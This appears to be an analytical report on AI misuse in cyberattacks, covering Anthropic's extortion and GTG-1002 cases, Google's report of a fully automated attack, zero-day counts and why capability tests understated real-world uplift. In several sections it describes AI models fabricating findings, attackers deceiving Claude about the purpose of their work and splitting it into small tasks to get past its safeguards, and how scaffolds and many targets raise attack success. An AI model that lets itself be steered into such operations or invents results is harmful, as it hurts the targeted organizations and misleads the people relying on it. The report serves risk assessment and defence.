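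Security firms usually publish indicators of compromise with their findings. These are details, such as internet addresses, domain names and file fingerprints, that defenders at other organizations can look for on their own networks. Outsiders can also use them to check the report. The argument over Anthropic's best-known case was mainly about these indicators.

### The data-extortion case of August 2025

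At the start of 2025, attackers mostly used AI to save time. Google's *AI risk and resilience* reports that state-sponsored groups were then using models to fix code, research vulnerabilities and write phishing messages, but largely failed to gain new offensive capabilities.

Anthropic's August 2025 report opened with the case of a single criminal who had used Claude Code to break into organizations, steal their data and threaten to publish it. Anthropic estimated that the operation had "potentially" affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. That is an estimate of the operation's reach, and some of the 17 may have lost nothing.

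The ransom amounts are slightly uncertain too. Anthropic says in one passage that the demands in the ransom notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and in another that demands occasionally exceeded $500,000. It doesn't say whether anyone paid.

The criminal supplied standing instructions and preferred methods. According to Anthropic, the model then made "both tactical and strategic decisions", such as which data to take and how to word the demands. It also analyzed the victims' finances to suggest how much to ask for. Three months later, Anthropic contrasted this operation with a newer one, saying that humans had been "very much still in the loop" in the earlier case. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a person can direct an operation and still leave many decisions to a model. But Anthropic published no measure of the human work in this case, so readers can't tell how much that work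 changed between the two operations.

Anthropic banned the accounts and began building an automated detector for this kind of activity. It shared technical indicators with "key partners" but published neither the indicators nor the victims' names. The instructions, attack summaries and ransom notes in the report are simulations, so they illustrate the case but aren't evidence for it.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

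Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign in mid-September 2025, spent ten days investigating its extent, and disclosed it publicly on November 13. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

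The attackers built software that divided each operation into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. They deceived the model about the purpose of the work. A person chose the target, and the model then searched for weaknesses, tested them, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. It stopped for human approval before breaking in, before using stolen passwords to go further, and before the final removal of data. According to Anthropic's shorter post about the case, there were perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign.

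Anthropic concluded that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and people the rest. It inferred this split from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation. Its report gives two examples of how the work was divided. In one, the AI spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In the other, the AI spent two to six hours extracting data, and a person spent five to twenty minutes.

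If the longest human time in each example is paired with the longest AI time, the human share is about 4 percent in the first and 5 percent in the second. Both are well below Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, so that estimate probably includes other human work, such as choosing targets and starting campaigns. It isn't clear whether it also includes building the software.

The operation relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and most of the attackers' own programming went into connecting them. Anthropic expected such attacks to spread because other groups could obtain the same tools. The model frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret. People therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

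Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. If so, the damage continued after the activity Anthropic could see. Anthropic did not disclose the victims, the tools or most of its evidence for blaming China, and it published no indicators of compromise.

On November 14, Anthropic corrected one number in the shorter post, changing the AI's claimed request rate from thousands per second to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". This lowers the claimed speed by a factor of several hundred or more. The full report gives the lower rate and argues that it "proves the use of an autonomous model". Several requests a second is too fast for someone typing, which shows that software was sending them. But the attackers had written that software, and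 the rate is little evidence of how many decisions the model made itself.

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues returned to the case and gave it the maximum risk score of 100. They found that GTG-1002 had used 30 of the catalogued techniques, and that dozens of attackers they rated medium risk had each used about as many. In their view, the way the group's software linked the techniques together set it apart. They also wrote that the group had compromised critical infrastructure as well as government targets, but they gave no further details. The original report had not mentioned critical infrastructure.

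### Criticism of the GTG-1002 report

Security researchers objected almost at once, mainly to the lack of evidence. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that Anthropic's report had no indicators of compromise and that defenders could already detect the off-the-shelf methods it described. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes him as saying that for defenders "there's nothing in the report". BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) includes a separate post in which Beaumont suspected that Anthropic had left out the indicators to avoid being challenged on them.

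The most detailed version of this complaint came from djnn, a pseudonymous offensive security specialist whom The Stack quotes at length. According to djnn, a threat report is meant to help others discover whether the same attackers are on their networks, so it normally lists addresses, file fingerprints, dates and tools. Anthropic's report had none of these and didn't explain how a defender might recognize an AI agent at work. Volexity's report a month earlier had included such indicators, though it described a different group and Volexity was working from the victims' side.

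Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. This answers the charge that Anthropic had nothing to share, and it partly meets the practical need for indicators, because those partners protect many networks. But it doesn't help anyone outside the group verify the report. BleepingComputer also asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

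In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why models would give attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time when everyone else got flattery, refusals and hallucinations. His question slightly misreads the figure, which is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the work the AI did. A model can do most of the work in an operation and still get much of it wrong. GTG-1002 also had software and staff to catch the errors, which most users don't have.

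Klein's own account probably qualifies the 80 to 90 percent figure more than the critics do. He told CyberScoop that building the software was the hardest part of the system and that people had done it. He also said that the model could not move from surveying a target to probing it for weaknesses until a person had reviewed the results. He called the operation the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. The figure is best understood as a share of the work of running attacks with a system that already existed.

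Critics also questioned how much the AI had helped. Ars Technica noted that few of the attacks succeeded and asked whether the group would have done better with more conventional methods. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the case but observed that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done just as well. Anthropic's report doesn't answer either question. It estimates how much labor the AI replaced but gives no success rate for comparable campaigns run by people.

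Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Daniel Card, another security researcher, dismissed the report as marketing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack. LeCun had an interest in the matter himself, because Meta competed with Anthropic and released open models. Anthropic also has a commercial interest. It ends the report by recommending AI for cyber defense and calls Claude's abilities "crucial" for that purpose. That interest is a reason to want outside confirmation, but the report also includes unflattering details about Claude, including its fabrications and how easily attackers deceived it.

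A few people wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American company's closely monitored model when they could run one of their own. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop, without direct evidence, that they might have wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to Washington. Klein based the attribution to China on overlaps with the infrastructure and behavior of known Chinese groups, and on a choice of targets that would suit China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked office hours, took weekends off, and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he couldn't disclose.

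SC Media listed what would normally corroborate a claim of this size, such as technical indicators, third-party validation, and government statements. It added that these can take time because victims must first finish their own investigations. The public record still appears to rest mostly on Anthropic's account. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware and the groups behind it, files GTG-1002 under Anthropic's report. The organizations and authorities that Anthropic notified could confirm or contradict parts of its account, but they probably couldn't check the 80 to 90 percent figure, which depends on records that only Anthropic holds.

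Press coverage added to the confusion. CyberScoop opened its story by saying that the hackers had used Claude to breach at least 30 organizations, but about 30 was the number they had targeted.

### Anthropic's cases from 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic was describing GTG-1002's methods as common among the attackers it investigated. Its report that month covered operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table summarizes the main cyber cases under Anthropic's internal labels.

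| Attacker | Targets | Reported outcome | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group (GTG-20006) | More than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Stole mail from at least eight organizations and over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority | Made each targeting decision and adjusted the automated work |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group (GTG-50014) | Companies including a technology provider and an airline | Stole over a terabyte from one company and, through another, data belonging to about 200 of its customers | Set general goals; AI agents did nearly all the work in one theft |
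| Chinese-speaking operators (GTG-10007) | About 50 organizations | Stole student data, entered a retailer's systems, and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month | Took part in intrusions; much of the research ran unattended |
| Russian-speaking criminal (GTG-50020) | About 30 AI companies in four days, after earlier victims | Stole about 26 gigabytes from one victim; failed to reach an unreleased Claude model | Directed some attacks and left others to run unsupervised |
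| French-speaking hacktivist (GTG-50029) | 42 organizations, many of them political | Got into at least 14 and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes | One person managing several AI agents |

The hacktivist got into a third of the organizations on the list, apparently a higher success rate than GTG-1002, which got into a handful out of 30. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic may count targets differently from case to case and the political groups may have been easier to attack. Still, the hacktivist worked alone and without the resources of a state. In the Chinese-speaking group, two of the operators were undergraduates. Anthropic concluded from cases like these that an attack's sophistication is no longer strong evidence of who is behind it.

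Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, and it warned that they weren't typical misuse. In all of them the attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have additional safeguards against it. The cases therefore show what attackers did with models well behind Anthropic's best.

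The report also distinguishes autonomy from harm, which the earlier discussion of GTG-1002 tended to conflate. Humans still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Automation made attacks cheaper and let one operator handle many victims at once, but Anthropic found no sign that automation determined how much damage each attack did.

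Anthropic published more evidence than it did in 2025, including indicators of compromise for several cases. This meets one of its critics' main objections, though Anthropic didn't describe it as a response to them. Most victims remain unnamed, and Anthropic describes human involvement only qualitatively, without percentages like those it gave for GTG-1002.

In July 2026, Microsoft independently documented activity related to one of the cases, according to CircleID's *Cyberattackers Are Using AI Across More of the Kill Chain, Anthropic Reports*. Microsoft described attacks on travelers through hotel and similar networks and linked them to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian group that Anthropic connects to GTG-20006. This is good evidence that the campaign was real and that Anthropic attributed it sensibly. But CircleID's summary of Microsoft's findings doesn't mention AI, so the findings as summarized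 there don't support Anthropic's description of what the model did.

### Google's report of an attack with no human in the loop

On November 16, 2026, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that several AI agents studied newly fixed flaws in widely used software, wrote attacks based on them, and carried them out without waiting for anyone's approval.

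GTG-1002 had left this step to people. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, a human operator approved each move from research to attack, partly because the model's findings needed checking. An attacker who removes that check accepts more failures in return for speed. Google's analysts did find that the new attacks were noisy and left plenty of traces for investigators to follow.

Google's evidence is more like an incident responder's than an AI provider's. Investigators examined a staging server, where the attackers kept tools and stolen material. Victim data on the server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Google describes the attackers as Russian-speaking because comments in the code were in Russian, but it does not name a group or a state. Otto's account doesn't include the number of victims or the severity of their losses.

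Code from a server can show that a system was designed to run unattended, and victim data next to it suggests that the system worked. Showing that nobody intervened is harder, because someone could have done so from another computer. People also had to build the system and give it access to AI models. The claim that no human was involved is strongest for the intrusions themselves, and Otto words it that way, saying there was no human in the loop "at any stage of the intrusion".

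The attackers combined leading commercial models with models on their own machines. A provider would have seen at most the work that went through its own service, so this system might have looked much less autonomous in one provider's records than on the server.

Whether it was the first depends on what counts as an attack. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described AI agents that collected material for the Chinese-speaking group on a fixed schedule with no human involved, but much of that material was public, so collecting it may not count. Google's claim also covers only attacks that people launched, not the break-ins that AI agents caused during developers' own tests.

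Google also reported signs of a wider acceleration. It counted 22 zero-days exploited in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. These totals include attacks with no known AI involvement. After the vendor fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work and were probably AI-generated.

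Google also sells products in this area. On the same day, it published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), a short post that presents the shift to autonomous attacks alongside a Gemini-based service for defending against them.

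## What misuse reports can and cannot establish

A misuse report can be evidence for four claims: that a model can do something, that attackers use it for that purpose, that they do so often, and that they achieve more than they would have without it. One confirmed case proves the first two but is weak evidence for the last two, which determine how much harm a model adds.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. A criminal group planned to use it against many victims at once, and Google may have prevented this by finding the exploit first. If Google is right about the exploit's origin, some model can help produce a working zero-day exploit, and at least one criminal group has used a model that way. But one exploit doesn't show how many others there are, or that this group needed AI to make it. *Look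 What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google counted 100 zero-days exploited by attackers in 2023, before the best models could do much more than beginner-level cyber tasks.

### Why counting reports doesn't measure misuse

The number of published cases depends on much more than the number of attackers. It is roughly a product:

published cases = attempts with the model × share that get past safeguards × share detected × share published

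Very different situations can produce the same number of published misuse cases. Suppose 100 attackers try to misuse a weak model and half get past its safeguards. The provider detects half of those 50 and publishes a fifth of the cases it detects, or five. Now suppose 10,000 attackers target a much stronger model whose safeguards stop 95 percent of them. The provider detects only 5 percent of the 500 who get through and again publishes a fifth of those cases, or five. Ten times as many attackers got past the safeguards of the second model, but outsiders would see five cases for each.

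Anthropic found that nobody had used its Fable and Mythos models for malicious cyber activity. Strong safeguards, limited access and undetected misuse would each produce this finding. A lack of capability can't explain it, given how well Mythos Preview did on the British institute's cyber ranges.

Misuse reports also cannot establish how common AI misuse is. Guru and colleagues' statistics on banned accounts, for example, cover only the attackers whom Anthropic caught and could classify. Nobody knows how many other attackers used Claude, or what share of all cyberattacks involve AI.

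A count of incidents can look much less alarming when a denominator is available. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), from a company that sells data on exploited flaws, lists 14 flaws that people found with the help of AI and attackers then exploited. The company knew of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, so attackers had exploited 1.3 percent of them, about the same share as for flaws in general. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be from about 0.7 to 2.2 percent, so the rate for AI-discovered flaws could still differ moderately from the general rate.

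The number of reported cases also depends on what each investigator can see. In the May case, Google did not believe that the criminals had used its own Gemini model, so it would not have found the plan in Gemini's records. Markovic (2026) writes in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that Google learned of the automated attacks it reported in November because the attackers had left a server exposed. A more careful group could have run the same system undetected.

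AI attack tools are still fairly easy to trace, but Google's analysts expect them to become stealthier as the underlying models improve. If the analysts are right, the number of detected cases could fall even as AI-driven attacks become more common.

Publication is selective too. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases for being notable, and official lists have their own criteria. VulnCheck runs decoys, which are real computers it leaves vulnerable to see who attacks them. In the first half of 2026, it saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against these decoys, and only 12 of the 61 were in the US government's public catalog of exploited flaws. That gap is large, though VulnCheck has an interest in pointing it out because it promotes a competing list.

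Finally, better detection can look like more misuse. VulnCheck's records show a sharp increase in exploited flaws among those published from 2024 onward. The increase came soon after three security firms began registering flaws in WordPress plugins (add-ons for websites) on a large scale, so much of it may reflect better record-keeping. The same doubt applies to the rising share of riskier accounts among those Anthropic banned.

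### Google's zero-day counts

Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of 8 per month in 2025. The August count received wide attention in November, but it does not by itself establish that AI nearly tripled the number of zero-day attacks.

The three figures make the rise look steadier than it was. Otto describes the 11 as an average for earlier in 2026, but *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives it as the average for January through August. That average implies 88 zero-days over the eight months, and subtracting August's 22 leaves 66, or about 9.4 a month. The count therefore averaged only slightly above its 2025 level from January through July, then more than doubled in August.

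Even 9.4 a month would come to 113 in a year, above Google's record count of 100 in 2023. The count fell to 78 in 2024, then rose to 90 in 2025. So there was probably some increase in 2026 even before August.

August's high count could be partly due to chance. If zero-days turned up independently at a rate of 9.4 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 3,000 months. But they often turn up together. Charrier and colleagues note that several attacks discovered in 2025 combined three or more flaws, and Google counts each flaw separately. If zero-days always came in threes, the chance of such a month would be about 1.5 percent, and the chance of at least one such month in eight would be about one in nine. The actual amount of clustering is presumably somewhere between these two cases.

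Google's method also affects when attacks appear in its figures. It counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was public, and it can include only cases that someone has detected and disclosed. Its annual figures use the date of disclosure. If the monthly figures do too, some of August's 22 may reflect attacks from earlier months. In 2025, for instance, criminals were exploiting Oracle's business software by August 9 at the latest, but executives at the victim organizations did not receive the extortion emails until late September.

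Causes other than attackers' use of AI could have raised the count. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. These vendors sell access to zero-day attacks to customers who may lack the skill to develop their own. State groups also remain active. CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the European Union's institutions, summarized an August 2026 report that the North Korean group Lazarus had used a Windows zero-day in a campaign of fake job offers. The summary doesn't mention AI, which is only weak evidence that Lazarus didn't use any.

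Researchers make some zero-days available to attackers by publishing them. CERT.at's *Tageszusammenfassung* (2026), a daily summary from Austria's computer emergency team, describes an anonymous researcher who was releasing working attacks on Microsoft's security software in a dispute with the company. New laws may also bring more cases to light. Veracode's *CISO Risk Intel Brief* notes that European rules requiring manufacturers to give warning within 24 hours took effect on September 11, 2026, too late to affect the August count.

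AI could even raise the count by helping defenders. A security team that uses AI to search its records may notice an attack it would previously have missed, and the count would rise even though attackers had done nothing new.

The table lists data that would help to separate these causes.

| Possible cause | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Attackers find or exploit new flaws with AI | Traces of AI in the attack code or on attackers' servers; growth among groups that rarely used zero-days before |
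| Attackers combine more flaws in each attack | The number of flaws rises faster than the number of separate attacks |
| Spyware vendors gain customers | Growth mainly among those customers, and in the phones and browsers they usually target |
| Defenders detect more | More discoveries of old attacks; no rise in attacks on a fixed set of decoys |
| Researchers publish attacks before a patch exists | Exploitation begins only after publication |
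| Reporting rules change | A jump when the rules take effect, mainly in reports from manufacturers |
| Several cases happen to fall in one month | A return to about 9 a month soon afterwards |

Little of this information is public. Even the first row is hard to fill in, because vulnerability records have no standard label for flaws found with AI (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). Cloud companies also often fix such flaws without registering them.

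Other counts provide only a partial check. VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers were already exploiting 23 percent of them by the day the flaws were published, compared with 29 percent in 2025. That is evidence against a surge in zero-days early in the year, but the data end in June. SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) reports that the US government's catalog gained 30 entries in August, compared with a three-year average of 18.9 a month, so August was busy by this measure too. But the catalog gained 32 entries in March 2025, when AI could hardly have been the main reason.

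In September, Google's own analysts published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which covers the months through August. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, quotes their conclusion that attackers were quickly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The analysts thought attackers might be using AI to study patches and work out how to attack computers that hadn't yet installed them.

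The totals fit this explanation reasonably well. Google recorded 127 exploited flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, an increase from about 10.6 to 17.6 a month. If these totals include the zero-days, flaws that vendors had already patched account for 50 to 60 percent of the increase. VulnCheck found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Anyone looking for AI's effect on attackers should therefore examine patched flaws at least as closely as zero-days.

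The August count is good evidence that defenders detected unusually many zero-day attacks that month, but by itself it is weak evidence that AI caused them. Google's discovery of an automated attack system on the exposed server is much stronger evidence of what attackers do with AI, but that system worked from patches, so most of its attacks probably wouldn't count as zero-days.

### Reported and estimated losses

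Estimates of total financial losses from cybercrime vary enormously, although losses might seem a more direct measure of harm. The FBI's complaint center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues contrast this with a 2026 estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, roughly 30 times as much. That estimate has a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

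The two figures measure different things. The FBI's figure includes only losses that victims reported to one American agency, and Anterola and colleagues treat it as a lower bound. The global estimate is scaled up from surveys of British businesses and American individuals, with spending on cybersecurity as a further check. It includes the cost of responding to and defending against attacks as well as direct losses, but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, which are harder to price. This matters for espionage campaigns such as GTG-1002, where the theft of information may be most of the harm.

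AI's contribution appears larger or smaller depending on the baseline. If AI added $10 billion in losses in one year, that would be 60 percent of the amount reported to the FBI, but 2 percent of the global estimate and far too little to detect within that estimate's margin of error. An extra $1 billion, the figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk, would be 0.2 percent of the global estimate. Anterola and colleagues caution that the California law counts damage from a single incident, so its $1 billion figure isn't directly comparable with an annual total.

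Even a large change in the global estimate would be hard to interpret. The estimate includes defensive spending, so it could rise if companies bought more protection out of fear of AI, even if attacks had not increased. It could also rise because of conventional fraud. To attribute part of an increase to AI, researchers would need to know which attacks used AI and what those attackers would have done without it.

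### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI and groups them by event. It could in principle supply a count of cyber misuse that doesn't depend on any one company, but its entry for GTG-1002 shows why this is difficult. The database lists the campaign as Incident 1263, with what appear to be 34 linked reports. One of these, *Anthropic Warns Cyberattack Barriers Have Fallen as AI Capabilities Accelerate* (2025), is a cryptocurrency news site's summary of Anthropic's report. It repeats the 80 to 90 percent figure and adds no independent evidence.

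If all 34 reports rely on Anthropic's account, they can't make it more certain that the account is correct. The press articles do help to preserve a record of what the company claimed and when, and some include criticism. The database's editors were suitably careful to write in the entry's title that the group "reportedly" used Claude.

There seems to be no published estimate of how much cyber misuse the database captures, but the share is almost certainly small. In a single year, Anthropic alone banned 832 accounts that it could classify and described only a few of them in any detail, so a database built from public reports could not have an entry for each. The database also can't include misuse that nobody detected, and it depends on people submitting the cases that become public.

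The database's incident count also depends on what its editors treat as one incident. GTG-1002 is one entry, though it had about 30 targets. On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using an open-source AI tool, designed for authorized security testing, against organizations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors since at least August. An editor could record that warning as one incident or, with enough information, as hundreds. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers use AI, although the database is useful for finding examples of a particular kind of attack.

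### Which thresholds an incident can settle

Like a successful test, a single incident can show that a model has reached a capability threshold, if investigators establish what the model did and how well defended the target was. Selective publication isn't a serious problem here, because even an unrepresentative case can show that the model has the capability.

Investigators have to identify the model because a threshold applies to one developer's model. The system that Google described in November used several commercial models together with others on the attackers' own machines. This case shows that attackers can automate intrusions with the models available in 2026, but not whether any one of those models met its developer's threshold or whether the combination did what none of them could have done alone.

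The lack of incidents is much less informative than their occurrence. A model may have a dangerous capability but cause no incidents because its safeguards hold, few people can access it, or attackers have not yet learned to use it well. A developer that has seen no misuse therefore still needs tests to show that its model is below a capability threshold.

One incident seldom shows whether an outcome threshold, such as Google's, has been reached. An incident report usually describes one successful attack and sometimes the loss it caused. It doesn't give the number of attempts, the usual success rate, or what any of these figures would have been without the model.

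Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that existing methods of measuring cyber risk assume human attackers whose characteristics are relatively stable. Losses from before capable models appeared are therefore an imperfect guide to what attackers would be doing now without them, since defenses, software and criminal markets have also changed.

If one intrusion caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and investigators had good evidence that the attackers couldn't have managed it without a particular model, few people would need a global estimate to conclude that the model had added severe harm. But the threshold is meant to prevent such harm, and by then it would have failed to do so.

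## Why tests suggested modest uplift while real campaigns were automated

In August 2025, OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 was below its High threshold for cyber capability. About six weeks later, Anthropic detected GTG-1002, the espionage group that was using Claude for most of the work in its intrusions. The tests and the campaign involved different companies' models, so the campaign does not disprove OpenAI's conclusion. But the models were probably similar in ability, and someone who had read only the test results would have had little reason to expect the campaign.

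The best explanation is that the testers and the attackers needed different things from a model. OpenAI's testers looked for difficult attacks that a model could complete without help. GTG-1002 needed a large amount of ordinary work done quickly. It had people to check that work, and enough targets to succeed even if most of the attacks failed. The software around the model probably mattered a lot too. Small test budgets and newer models also contributed, but they explain more about 2026 than 2025.

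### Ordinary skills at greater speed

GTG-1002 relied mostly on freely available tools and used the model for labor. According to Anthropic, the system worked on several targets in parallel and could resume a days-long operation without a person having to reconstruct the earlier work.

To be rated High in OpenAI's tests, a model had to excel at professional-level puzzles, real software flaws and the cyber range, so one that could run ordinary attacks cheaply but struggled with harder exploits would have stayed below the threshold. The scores also didn't measure how many people the same work would have required without the model, or how many attacks one operator could supervise at once.

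Anthropic's data on banned accounts also suggest that rare expertise contributes little to how dangerous an attacker with AI is. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, so skill accounts for about 8 percent of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used was an equally weak predictor. However, Anthropic designed the score, had Claude grade the attackers' skill, and gave extra points for using coding agents, so the result partly reflects Anthropic's view of what is risky.

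This explanation fits the campaign well, but OpenAI had looked for more than expert skill. Its High threshold explicitly covers removing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, and its cyber range was an attempt to test whole operations. OpenAI had identified the right danger, but its decision rule required more skill than a model needs to remove those bottlenecks.

### A few human decisions

Success on a cyber range usually means that a model finishes the attack alone. This is a demanding standard, because a single failure can end the run even if a person could easily fix it.

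*Illustration: one attack with ten stages.* Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing each stage, given that it has passed the earlier ones. Its chance of completing the attack without help is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

or about 35 percent. Now suppose a person takes over at five of the stages and always gets through them. Only the other five depend on the model, so the chance of success rises to 0.9^5, or 59 percent. If instead a person notices every failure and has the model try that stage once more, with the same chance of success, each stage succeeds 99 percent of the time and the whole attack 90 percent of the time.

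The model is equally capable in all three cases, but a test of full autonomy would show only the 35 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, similarly warns that benchmarks can understate real-world risk when a system fails in situations that a human could easily handle.

GTG-1002's operators approved the main steps and also had to check the model's findings, some of which were false. An agent working alone might have based the rest of an attack on a password that didn't work.

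In OpenAI's tests, the main GPT-5 reasoning model occasionally solved range scenarios with hints but never without them, which suggests that a little help can matter. But human involvement isn't enough by itself. In the RAND trial, which began the month Anthropic detected GTG-1002, people with access to similar models almost never completed the harder attack chains. They did the work themselves and asked a chatbot for advice, whereas GTG-1002 had the model do the work and people review it. The participants were also less experienced than state hackers, so the division of labor may not be the only reason for the difference.

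We don't know how much the human decisions helped GTG-1002, because Anthropic doesn't report how often the operators corrected the model rather than approving its proposals.

### Many targets

An attacker who doesn't care which organization falls can succeed with a model that usually fails.

*Illustration: one attacker with 30 targets.* Suppose the attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking into each target, and the outcomes are independent. The chance of at least one success is

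1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 0.96

or about 96 percent. On average, the attacker breaks into three of the 30.

A system that failed nine times out of ten would break into about three of 30 targets. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins out of roughly 30 targets, so the campaign is compatible with a system that unreliable. This makes some of OpenAI's test results look more worrying. The smaller GPT-5 model solved one cyber range scenario in 2 of 30 attempts, and at that rate an attacker with 30 equally weak targets would have an 87 percent chance of breaking into at least one.

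The 96 percent figure assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. The chance of at least one success can be much lower if they all depend on the same uncertain method. Suppose the method has a one-in-five chance of working at all, and that it then succeeds against half the targets. Each target still has a 10 percent chance of being breached, but the chance of at least one success is only about 20 percent. If the attacks are independent but some targets are easier than others, and the average chance is still 10 percent, the chance of at least one success is higher than 96 percent.

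Testers gave models enough attempts at the puzzles, although they are often said to have given too few. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) list the number of attempts behind several published scores in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts per puzzle for o3, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These numbers are comparable to the number of organizations that GTG-1002 targeted.

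The more important difference is between retrying one target and trying many targets once each. A tester can reset a puzzle after each failure, but Wei and colleagues point out that a real system may record what happened and respond, for instance by locking an account after several wrong passwords. An attacker can start fresh by moving to another organization.

Repeated attempts on the same target tend to help less than they would if each attempt had the same independent chance of success. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws in 5 percent of software projects with one attempt at each, and in over 33 percent with 30. If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance, the second figure would be 79 percent. Some projects were probably much harder for the model than others, so it kept failing on the same ones. An attacker can abandon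 those projects and look for easier targets, but a tester's score includes them.

### The attackers' software

The scaffold around a model can greatly improve its results. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold in which the model plans an attack in broad terms and specialized programs carry out the details. It was tested on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, using publicly known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4 reached important machines or data in 37 of the networks with this scaffold, but in only 3 with a simpler scaffold and instructions written with an expert's help.

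Successful attacks took less than an hour and cost at most $15 in model fees. With the better scaffold, even Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model, succeeded in most of the networks. A tester who used only the simpler scaffold would have wrongly concluded that mid-2025 models could rarely attack this kind of network.

People wrote the specialized programs, so the model alone doesn't account for the 37 successes. The same is true of GTG-1002, whose software Anthropic's Jacob Klein called the hardest part of the system to build. If a small, old model works almost as well as a new one, the danger may come from the scaffold, and the developer would do little to reduce it by restricting one new model.

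Attackers can also keep improving a scaffold after testing ends. Wei and colleagues raised an open-weight model's success rate on a set of high-school-level puzzles by more than 40 percent relative to its starting rate. They used only eight hours of computing time on one advanced AI chip, with no stronger model or outside knowledge. GTG-1002 couldn't have retrained Claude as the owner of an open-weight model can, but it could refine its instructions and how it divided up the work.

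These experiments show that better scaffolds could explain the whole gap between the tests and the campaign. Whether they did is less certain, because nobody has published a comparison of how Claude performs in GTG-1002's software and in a typical tester's scaffold.

### Test budgets

Testers can also underestimate a model by stopping it too early. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI warns that a model with a 5 percent success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million, a large enough difference to change a decision about a threshold.

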